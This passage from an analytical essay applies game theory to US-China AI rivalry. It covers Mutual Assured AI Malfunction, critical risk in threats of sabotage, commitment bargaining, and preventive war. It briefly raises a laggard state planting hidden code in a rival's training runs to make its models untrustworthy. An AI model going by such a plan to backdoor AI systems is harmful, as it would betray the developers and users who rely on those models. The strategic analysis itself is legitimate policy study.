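The numerator is what a side gives up by yielding, and the denominator is everything it stands to lose by holding firm. In the Chicken table from Slantchev's notes, the critical risk is 2/6, or about 0.33. This is higher than the 0.2 in the notes because the formula assumes that the rival has already taken a stand, so yielding always means losing.

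The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The leader wins if it goes on to dominate and yields if it accepts limits on its AI. The laggard wins if the leader accepts those limits and yields if it lets the leader go ahead. Disaster is a major war for both.

| | Win | Yield | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 6 | −30 | 0.10 |
| Laggard that expects subjugation | 5 | −10 | −30 | 0.43 |
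| Laggard that expects to stay a secure second | 5 | 2 | −30 | 0.09 |

The leader wants to dominate, but it would still do well under limits, so it accepts no more than a 10 percent chance of war. A laggard that expects subjugation accepts up to 43 percent. Winning is worth less to it than to the leader, with a payoff of 5 instead of 10, but it has far more to fear from losing.

Now suppose this laggard can start a process with a 25 percent chance of ending in war unless the leader stops. The leader gets 6 by stopping and an average of 0 by holding firm, even if it is sure to win whenever war is avoided, so it should stop. The laggard would run the same risk in the hope that the leader gives way, since its average is −3.75, compared with −10 for yielding. Any risk between 10 and 43 percent would work the same way. The laggard that expects to stay a secure second has no such range, because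 any risk large enough to move the leader is too large for it to run.

Doubling all of one side's payoffs, or adding the same number to each of them, leaves its critical risk unchanged, so the result doesn't require comparing one country's suffering with another's. The result also holds under large changes in how bad the war would be. The first laggard's tolerance would fall to the leader's only if war were worth about −145 to it, almost five times as bad as in the table.

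The result is much more sensitive to what the laggard thinks losing would mean. With the other payoffs fixed, the laggard accepts more risk than the leader only if it values yielding at less than 1.5. A government can cross that line without any change in the balance of power if its view of its rival's intentions changes. There are some signs of alarm in China. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, September 2026) notes that China's state security minister had recently written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a minister can worry about infrastructure without expecting subjugation, and Delaney observes that influential people in China are more often skeptical than Americans are that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

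If the leader thought that stopping would let the laggard take over, yielding might also be worth −10 to it, and its critical risk would rise to 0.50, above the laggard's. A laggard that wants its threat to work therefore has a reason to restrain its own projects. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but would be more open to a deal if China also slowed down.

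Pride can have a similar effect. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might portray negotiating under such a threat as giving in to blackmail. If this cut the leader's payoff for yielding from 6 to 2, its critical risk would double to 0.20. Delaney suggests that the United States could avoid this problem by saying it is slowing down because of its own safety concerns. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would make that explanation easier to believe.

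### Making escalation believable

Even the laggard that expects subjugation would not choose a certain war, because war is worth −30 to it and yielding is worth −10. The leader can therefore work out that a threat to start a certain war is a bluff. However, the laggard can credibly threaten a risk of war.

Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Andreas Kluth's column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* retells Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because the fire would kill them both. But either can behave in ways that make an accident more likely, until the other can no longer tolerate the risk.

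A cyberattack on a data center could create this kind of risk, since it might spread to the electrical grid or look like the opening of a larger attack. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack could seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. This danger gives the threat of sabotage much of its force, but nobody can set the risk precisely. If the laggard aims for 25 percent and the true figure is 50, it has taken more risk than it chose to accept.

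A declared red line can add to the pressure by making it worse to back down. Suppose the laggard has publicly promised to act and would lose 3 points through humiliation if it didn't. Its payoff from yielding falls from −10 to −13, and its critical risk rises from 0.43 to 0.51. The same humiliation would raise the secure laggard's critical risk from 0.09 to 0.17, above the leader's. A public commitment can therefore do more for a state with moderate fears than for one that is already desperate, if the leader believes the humiliation would be real.

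Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, and say that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were building the next generation on their own. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis replies that this is as late as one could possibly react. A recursion might also move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier lines with more margin for error.

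They also argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft, which would probably intrude on NATO countries more often if they were sure that nobody would shoot them down. These are good examples of ambiguity deterring people, but ambiguity makes a poor commitment. A government that never said where its line was can let a rival cross it and deny that anything happened, so it avoids the humiliation that would have made its threat believable.

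Delaney recalls that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might think the next one is another bluff.

The laggard could also take the decision to attack out of its government's hands. It could give a military cyber unit standing orders to attack once its intelligence services reported a recursion, or it could automate the response. In theory this makes the threat credible, because the government could no longer change its mind. The leader would also have to know about the arrangement, as with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. In practice the trigger is a weakness because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, AI development has no event as unmistakable as the launch of a nuclear missile. An automatic response could start a war over a false alarm, while a commander told to use his judgment could decide it was wiser to wait.

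A laggard might also plant hidden code in the leader's training runs, or claim that it had. Delaney thinks this could stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive military work. A false claim takes almost no effort, so the leader has reason to doubt any such claim but can't easily disprove it.

Finally, the laggard can escalate in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early escalation works as a message when words have failed, and Abecassis agrees that small steps might help a state show its determination. But a bluffer can take small steps too. With the payoffs in the table, even the secure laggard would run a total risk of up to about 9 percent, so steps that add up to less than that can't show the leader which kind of laggard it faces. The leader can tell only when the risk is close to the 10 percent it is willing to bear, which leaves little room for error.

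### Covert sabotage and open threats

The attacks a laggard can use most easily reveal the least to the leader. If a training run fails and the developers blame a faulty chip, the laggard has gained some time but communicated nothing. Covert sabotage also carries less risk of war, so it does little to show how much risk the laggard would accept. A missile strike sends a clear message, but it could start the war that both sides want to avoid.

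Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang value covert attacks partly because they leave few signs, yet their proposal, MAIM, also depends on every state knowing that its rivals are ready to use them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, because the risk of losing a project deters states no matter who causes the loss.

That answer holds for what Abecassis calls deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted action likely to fail, but not for deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the action succeeds. An anonymous saboteur can keep the leader from getting a working system. But a leader that doesn't know who attacked it can't tell what would satisfy the attacker, and the laggard can't build a reputation from attacks that nobody attributes to it. Anonymity therefore helps a laggard that only wants to slow the leader down, but hurts one that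 wants a concession.

The laggard also has options between claiming the attack openly and hiding it. It could deny the attack in public and admit it privately to the leader's government. The leader would then know who had attacked it, and neither government would have to explain to its voters or generals why it hadn't hit back. But without a public commitment, the laggard could retreat more easily. The laggard could also leave traces that point to it without proving anything, though the leader might miss them or blame a third country.

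Better cybersecurity would make the choice harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if covert and cyber sabotage stopped working, deterrence would have to rest on threats of missile strikes and would become unstable. A leader that protects its networks therefore leaves the laggard with only the weapons it is least likely to use. The leader may gain if the laggard then gives up, but if the laggard is desperate, the first attack will be much more violent. For this reason, Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM should avoid the highest grade of security for AI projects, so that rivals can see what is going on and don't feel driven to use missiles. He also suggests building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

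### Retaliation, compellence and copying

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the leader can deter sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They add that a missile strike on a data center would probably be even riskier, and that China's leaders might prefer the chance of American domination to the chance of nuclear war. The leader can strengthen this deterrence by committing to massive retaliation. A commitment that gave any sabotage a 50 percent chance of causing war would deter even the laggard that expects subjugation, which would accept at most a 43 percent chance. But the leader would accept at most a 10 percent chance, so it would have to commit to retaliation it would never choose at the time.

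The laggard's own AI projects and economy are also targets, and losing them would make winning less valuable. Suppose retaliation lowers the laggard's payoff from winning from 5 to 2, even when the leader gives way. If the laggard expects subjugation, its critical risk drops only from 0.43 to about 0.38, because it would still avoid a loss of 10 by winning. If it expects to stay a secure second, winning is now worth the same as yielding, so it has no reason to make threats. Retaliation against a rival's data centers is therefore likely to deter the less frightened states, which were already the less dangerous ones.

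Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the idea that the laggard would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that a state threatening to stop it is defending itself. If other governments agreed, they would no longer see the laggard as the side that started the fight. But that would be a large change in norms. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people now regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a laggard that acted before norms changed would still be blamed.

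The laggard may also have to compel the leader, which is harder than deterring it. Abecassis thinks that even a red line at the recursion is open to salami tactics, because progress toward it is already under way and will speed up smoothly. He also finds the proposal circular, because MAIM is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not be able to tell when to carry out the threat.

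Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a leader loses nearly as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, which gives it little reason to stop voluntarily. In the illustrative payoffs, suppose that a leader gets 6 if it accepts limits and 5 if its project is sabotaged, because it has wasted its investment. If there were no risk of war, the leader would do better to continue unless sabotage succeeded at least 80 percent of the time. A chance of war just over one in ten would also be enough to stop it.

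The first of these standards may be impossible to meet. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project, not end it, because developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier point. He estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, and AI development continued at a slower pace. If he is right, the laggard has to rely on punishment, and MAIM comes to involve threats of war instead of states only disabling each other's dangerous projects.

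Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined leader. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could push the leader toward safer ones, and protecting its projects would use up resources. If it refused to talk and kept fortifying, it would also reveal its intentions to rivals. Delaney counts sabotage as serious when it sets the leader back by six months, which is about the present American lead. A delay that long could close the gap if the laggard kept working at full speed, but Delaney expects the United States to escalate in that case.

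A fast follower may do better by copying the leader. Delaney expects that if progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing model weights, no large gap will open and sabotage will be unnecessary. Attacking the leader's laboratories would also hurt the copier, since ChinaTalk's estimate implies that the Chinese lag would roughly double if Chinese developers could not take from American ones. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that stealing weights is a form of MAIM because it shrinks the gap. But Delaney notes that a country with far fewer chips might not keep up even with identical models. A recursion could also move too fast for any copier to keep up.

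A laggard that is confident it can copy the leader's models values yielding at about 2 rather than −10, so its threats carry little weight. It becomes dangerous only if it can no longer copy them, which the leader can cause by improving its own security. Washington has good reasons to protect American models from theft, but successful protection could turn a patient follower into a state that would risk a war.

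## The case that neither side gains when both commit

In the arguments for the leader and for the laggard, one side commits and the other responds, but both can commit at once. A leader might make its AI program very hard to stop while the laggard gives its cyber forces standing orders to sabotage that program. Asking which side commitment favors is then misleading, because each side can be right that committing would help it and both can still end up worse off.

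### When both bargainers try to commit

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's verbal account of this danger into a formal model in 1982. Two bargainers each announce a demand. If the demands clash, each must stick to its own or back down and suffer a penalty. When they make their demands, neither knows how large its penalty would be, just as a president can't be sure how badly voters will react if she drops a public promise. Each later learns its own penalty but not the other's.

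Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, simplified the model. Two sides divide a prize worth 1. With probability q, a side would lose more than the whole prize by backing down, so it sticks to its demand. Otherwise it loses nothing by backing down. If only one side is stuck, the other takes what is left. If neither is stuck, each takes what the other offered and they share the remainder equally. If both are stuck, they get nothing.

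Let q be 0.4, and suppose the two sides were about to split the prize evenly. One side could gain by demanding 0.75 instead, because its rival would back down whenever it was free to. The side demanding 0.75 would then expect 0.525 and its rival 0.315. But the rival has the same incentive to demand more. In the equilibrium that Dutta describes, each side demands 0.7, both are stuck 16 percent of the time, and each expects 0.42 instead of the 0.5 from an even split. A side would do worse by settling for the 0.3 on offer, or by demanding more than 0.7, because its rival would then refuse to back down even when it could.

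When commitments usually fail (q below one-half), every equilibrium in this model carries some chance of deadlock. Many of the commitments open to states, such as red lines that a government may or may not enforce, could be of this kind. More reliable commitments can help. At a q of 0.6, an even split is stable, because a side that asks for more will probably meet a rival that can't give way. But the greedy equilibrium also survives, in which each side demands 0.8 and the chance of deadlock is 36 percent.

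Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen returned to the problem in 2008. In their model, a side can pay a small fee to attempt a commitment. If attempts never fail, there are three possible outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side does, or there is a high chance of conflict. If attempts can fail, the only outcome is that both sides try to commit, and sometimes both succeed. The table below assumes that each attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time, that a side takes the whole prize if only its attempt succeeds, and that the two split it evenly if neither succeeds. A's expected share is listed first.

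| | B stays flexible | B tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| **A tries to commit** | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.42 |

Each side gets more by trying to commit, whatever the other does. So both try, and both end up with 0.42 when they could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. The result holds as long as the fee is below 0.12.

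Here, deadlocked sides lose only the prize, but in a contest over AI, deadlock could mean war. If war added a loss to each side of more than three-quarters of the prize's value, trying to commit would no longer be the best reply to a rival that was also trying, and the game would become Chicken. If the added loss were twice the prize, for example, each side would try half the time, and the chance of war would be 4 percent. Fear of war makes both sides more cautious, but each would still like to be the only one committed.

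Dutta thinks Ellingsen and Miettinen find deadlock too easily. In their model, a failed attempt forces a side to back down even if its rival is about to give way, and it is hard to think of a device that does this. He also shows that the pessimistic results depend on what each side knows. Deadlock disappears if both sides face the same cost of backing down, which can take any value in a range, and both learn it almost exactly before choosing whether to yield. A greedier demand makes yielding more painful for the rival, so the rival becomes more likely to stick to its own demand. In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024), Dutta found that "familiar" bargainers agree immediately. This is reassuring for Washington and Beijing only if each can judge the other's cost of backing down.

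A deadlock may not be permanent. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that wear off at random. Both sides begin with incompatible offers and reach agreement once one side's commitment decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. In talks over AI, however, the leader can keep building during the deadlock, and a trailing power that sees this has less reason to wait.

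Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. In Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, pairs of strangers divided 12 euros. One proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When responders could commit in advance to a minimum share, theory predicted that they would demand 10 euros, but most asked for about half. When both players could commit at the same time, both also committed to about half, and almost no bargains failed in the later rounds.

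These commitments were certain to hold, and both players saw them before the proposal, so the experiment left out the uncertainty that drives Crawford's result. The players also had an obvious fair division, six euros each, and the United States and China have no equivalent.

### Two threats of sabotage with no agreed threshold

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each side would stand ready to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that these threats would be dangerous even if both governments wanted to avoid war. They see no obvious point at which to attack, and they think intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would therefore watch the other with what they call "an intensity verging on paranoia", and might easily misread what it saw.

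They also doubt that the threat is believable, because they think neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The two objections seem to conflict, since a threat that nobody believes can't put anybody on a hair trigger. Both could hold if the threat is too weak to stop a determined leader but strong enough to frighten both sides in a crisis.

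Mazarr adds that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which rested on each side's ability to retaliate. MAIM depends on threatening to strike whenever a rival makes progress, which neither side had to do during the Cold War.

Suppose a state could reliably prevent a rival's breakthrough by striking, but would suffer 10 units of expected harm from war, while a breakthrough would do it 40 units of harm. Striking is worthwhile if the state thinks the breakthrough is more than 25 percent likely. If the state could retaliate effectively even after a breakthrough, so that the harm fell to 12.5 units, it would need to be more than 80 percent sure. A state that expects to be attacked anyway has less to lose by striking, so its threshold is lower. Its rival can work this out and lower its own threshold.

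MAIM's defenders can answer that superintelligence may end secure retaliation, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. If so, the stable Cold War arrangement isn't available. Mazarr, who expects gradual and uneven progress, replies that no single moment will offer anyone the chance to impose absolute hegemony. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise concludes that building AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

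The argument therefore depends mainly on how quickly a lead in AI becomes a lead in power. Mazarr admits that what governments believe about this matters as much as the truth. In February 2026 he judged that neither side was acting as though a decisive moment was near, but one alarming breakthrough could change what they believe.

### From mutual sabotage to a shared interest in restraint

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of increasingly complex games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two economies grow most if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both sabotage.

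Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the final game, he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. These risks could make it worthwhile for both to cooperate on nonproliferation.

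The payoffs below are not Root's. They are invented to show how adding such features can change a game.

| Version | Neither sabotages | Only one sabotages (saboteur, victim) | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 4 each | 5, 0 | 1 each |
| With wonder weapons | 4 each | 8, −3 | 1 each |
| With wonder weapons and a shared loss of 5 from any sabotage | 4 each | 3, −8 | −4 each |

In the one-shot game, a state gains 1 by sabotaging a rival that holds back. Wonder weapons raise that gain to 4 and lower the victim's payoff to −3. Even a government with no wish to dominate would then have a strong reason to sabotage its rival, to avoid being the victim itself.

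Root's result on repetition is surprising because repeating a prisoner's dilemma usually makes cooperation easier. A state that cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. With the one-shot payoffs, that threat is enough to sustain cooperation if each state gives the next round at least 25 percent as much weight as the present one. With wonder weapons, the threshold rises to 57 percent. One possible explanation, though this is an inference, is that a wonder weapon could leave the victim unable to punish anyone. The saboteur would then collect 8 in every round instead of 4, so restraint would not be its better choice however much weight it gave to future rounds.

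The shared loss changes the game more fundamentally by making mutual restraint an equilibrium, because a state now gets 4 by holding back if its rival does too, and only 3 by sabotaging. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, because a state that expects sabotage loses 4 by joining in and 8 by holding back. A state should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will too. If the shared loss were 10, it would need to be only 40 percent sure.

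The RAND model that Tan discusses, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), leads to a similar result, and the countries in it may also still race. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to managing risk.

The model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the risks and benefits in the same way, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. In the table's last version, suppose one government believes the shared loss would be 5 and the other believes it would be 2. The second government expects 6 from sabotaging a restrained rival and 4 from restraint, so it would cheat, and the first government would have no reason to trust it. Timing is also a problem, because if the dangers build up gradually, they may become frightening enough to support restraint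 only after wonder weapons have made cheating more tempting.

### Resilience as an alternative to threats

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to reduce what a state would lose if its rival pulled ahead. The United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI projects and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

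The last part, resilience, matters most to Mazarr. The United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and add spare capacity so that no single attack could cripple it. It would also prepare the rest of society by improving cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure, and practicing how to operate while damaged systems are down. An attacker would then expect retaliation whatever it did. Mazarr thinks nuclear peace worked the same way.

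Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, and they would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military forces as those forces change. Their priority is to avoid strategic disaster whatever path AI takes, while leaving American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. This is nearly the reverse of Schelling's burned bridge, since the state gains security by keeping its options.

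An obvious reply, based on what both plans contain, is that resilience helps a leader extend its lead. A leader that hardens its data centers and keeps investing looks much like one preparing to sprint. Frelinger and Mueller also want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, which would do little to reassure a laggard.

In the earlier example, suppose the leader's defenses reduce a strike's chance of success to 20 percent. The laggard would then lose 10 by striking and prevent an expected loss of at most 8, so it should never attack. But it would still lose 40 if the leader broke through, so if it sees the defenses going up, its best time to strike is before they are finished. The leader's resilience reduces this pressure to strike early only if the laggard is also resilient enough to lose much less than 40 from a breakthrough.

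Mazarr answers part of this. If the laggard could never have hit hundreds of American targets anyway, American defenses take little away from it. Resilience can also help the laggard. Jackson, in a July 2026 paper for RAND, suggests that a country that loses the initial sprint could still come out ahead in the long run if it manages the risks of AI better. Early adopters may suffer badly from disruption that later ones can avoid. This should make second place less frightening, provided the winner doesn't use its lead to stop the loser from catching up.

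### Stability when one side or both can commit

The table below uses the bargaining example for a rough comparison. In it, only a side with credible commitments can attempt to commit, and the attempt holds 40 percent of the time. The last column is an inference about AI.

| Who has credible commitments | Leader's expected share | Laggard's expected share | Chance of deadlock | Main danger in a contest over AI |
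|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0% | The laggard attacks before the leader's commitment is complete |
| Only the laggard | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0% | The leader hides its work or rushes to escape the threat |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 16% | Neither can back down, or one misreads the other |

If only the leader can commit, the zero in the table is misleading because it assumes that the laggard always accepts what is left, which is nothing 40 percent of the time. A laggard that expects subjugation might prefer to fight. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* contains a similar warning that a side may turn to extreme measures if it thinks, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing.

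The political scientist Robert Powell found a similar tension in bargaining between unequal powers. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996), he observed that a weak party is less likely to let talks break down, but that its weakness leads the stronger party to demand more, which makes rejection more likely. He considered the net effect unclear. For AI, this implies that a leader with credible commitments is safest when it asks for less than it could get.

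If only the laggard can commit, peace is more likely as long as it demands something the leader can accept. Limits on the most dangerous projects would still leave the leader rich and secure, but giving up its lead might not. This arrangement may not last, because the leader has good reason to make commitments of its own, such as promising to retaliate for sabotage, and has more resources to do so. The laggard's threat also still needs a threshold, so a false alarm could start a war even if only the laggard has committed.

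When both can commit, the result depends heavily on what they commit to. Two promises to retaliate after an attack can coexist for decades, because neither takes effect until somebody attacks, but if both sides promise to attack on suspicion, one mistaken report is enough to start a war. A leader and a laggard are most likely to end up with a mix, in which the laggard vows to sabotage any project that crosses a line and the leader vows to retaliate for any sabotage. Each vow might work alone, but together they mean that if the leader crosses the line, perhaps without realizing where it was, the laggard must sabotage the project and the leader must retaliate, even if both governments would rather stop.

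## What the laggard stands to lose

In the earlier illustration of critical risk, a laggard that expected subjugation would accept up to a 43 percent chance of war, and one that expected to remain a secure second would accept only 9 percent. Which expectation is more reasonable depends on how far a lead in AI would shift the balance of power.

### Why a rising state can't buy peace

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. Delaney illustrates the puzzle with two invented countries in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville. If Weakville handed over 80 percent of what they would fight over, both would avoid the costs of war.

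One of Fearon's explanations for war is that states hide their real strength and so can't agree on a fair deal. Another is that they can't commit themselves to keeping a deal, which matters most when the balance of power is about to shift. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't guarantee that it will honor them later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a chance. In an AI race, the leader is the rising state. The laggard is declining if its chance of winning a fight is falling, even if its own AI keeps improving.

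Suppose the two states have one unit of benefits to divide now and another in each of ten later rounds. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. Suppose also that the laggard would win a war now with probability 0.45 and, for the moment, that war destroys nothing. Attacking now is then worth 0.45 × 11, or 4.95 units, to the laggard.

If the laggard keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole unit today. In later rounds the leader will give it only what it could then expect to win by fighting. If the laggard's chance of winning falls to 0.40, peace is worth up to 1 + (10 × 0.40), or 5, so the leader can offer just enough to prevent an attack. If its chance falls to 0.15, peace is worth at most 2.5, and the laggard attacks.

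In general, with N later rounds and a chance of winning that falls from q to q′, an attack pays when:

N(q − q′) > 1 − q

The left side is what the laggard loses in later rounds by waiting. The right side is the most the leader can add to the laggard's share today to make up for that loss.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) analyzes a fuller version of the same model, in which the game never ends but each round counts for a little less than the one before. Ten later rounds correspond to each round being worth about 91 percent of the previous one. War destroys a share d of the benefits. If Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, very patient states are sure to fight when Δ(1 − d) > d.

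The destruction gives the laggard something to bargain with later, because a leader that would lose a fifth of the benefits by fighting should accept a smaller share in return for peace. The table applies Powell's reasoning to the example, with a starting chance of 0.45 and ten later rounds. It shows the largest share of the benefits that a war now could destroy and still be worth starting for the laggard.

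| Laggard's later chance of winning | If a later war would be as destructive as a war now | If the leader could later win at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Never worth starting | Never worth starting |
| 0.15 | 18% | 49% |
| 0 | 26% | 80% |

A laggard that can still make any war ruinous for the leader should not start one now, unless the war would do fairly little damage. This is true even if it has no chance of winning later. But a laggard that expects to lose the power to hurt the leader should accept a terrible war now.

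The middle column is the most favorable to peace because it assumes the laggard keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If a dominant leader kept those savings instead, the 18 percent would rise to about 71 percent. The model also fits a full war better than sabotage, which delays a shift in power without settling who wins.

The speed of the laggard's decline matters as much as its size. Suppose war destroys nothing and the laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.45 to 0.15 in six equal steps, one per round. The leader can then keep the peace throughout by handing over 0.95 of the unit in the first round, 0.85 in the second, and so on down to 0.45 in the sixth. A sudden fall of the same size leads to war because the leader can't hand over all those amounts at once.

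### Would a lead in AI become dominance?

A decisive strategic advantage is power great enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner:

- military and cyber power that other states can't resist
- defenses that would stop even a large nuclear strike
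- explosive economic growth
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system

In his 2025 chapter in the same collection, Fearon argues in detail against most of this list. He points out that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads have not stopped North Korea's nuclear program. Economic growth from AGI would therefore not let one nuclear power conquer another. To overcome its rival's deterrent, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defense.

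Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a perfect missile defense is likely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could also use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the leader did have a perfect missile defense, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the leader's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

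He admits that his argument would fail if AI made highly effective mind control possible, but he considers this fanciful. He expects propaganda to produce more division and distrust and doubts that it could bring a whole population into line.

If this argument is right, the laggard has less reason to attack but is better able to resist. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where strength decides, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, where each side bids by accepting risk and the one that cares more can win. A nuclear-armed laggard could therefore refuse the leader's demands on vital matters even after losing the race. If so, its most believable threat is to defend itself later rather than sabotage the leader now.

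The laggard could still lose more than market share. Fearon expects AI to improve the targeting of ordinary weapons, and he notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An early adopter might seize disputed territory, or stop a rival from seizing it. For China, this could mean losing any prospect of taking Taiwan by force. A government might accept considerable risk to avoid such a loss, even though it is far from subjugation.

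Hendrycks and his co-authors base MAIM on the opposite view, that superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. Delaney puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50 percent if only one country develops superintelligence. He stresses that treaties signed beforehand would then be unenforceable, because other countries could no longer punish the leader for breaking them.

One commenter on his essay, who had spent some time studying the question, put the chance below 10 percent. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread slowly. These estimates are personal judgments, and the gap between them reflects how little anyone knows. In his longer study of deterrence, Delaney accepts that neutralizing a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened would be very difficult, possibly even for an early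 superintelligence.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it gives governments little guidance. Fearon, who anticipated the problem, argues that if AI might do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. Racing for such powers would make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them.

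Mazarr argues that change will be gradual, and his argument doesn't require anyone to know the limits of superintelligence. Fearon supports it by pointing out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. In the example above, this spreads the shift in power over many rounds, so the leader can keep the peace by making concessions gradually.

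Fearon's case seems stronger than the case for rapid dominance, at least for a rival with well-protected nuclear forces and time to adapt. It is weaker if the gains come in a few months, because a government can't redesign its nuclear forces that quickly.

### Which side is more likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied when AGI might lead a state to attack before the balance of power moved against it. They developed variables that shape the pressure to attack and applied them to three scenarios. They examined the political consequences of rapid progress toward AGI and did not address the technical question of whether that progress will happen.

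The latest version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still concludes, like the first, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms and that attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI appear more likely than attacks to prevent one.

This counts against the laggard's threats, since sabotaging a leader that is close to AGI is an attempt to prevent a monopoly. It also gives the laggard reason to fear an attack by the leader, which is the state that would attack to preserve a monopoly.

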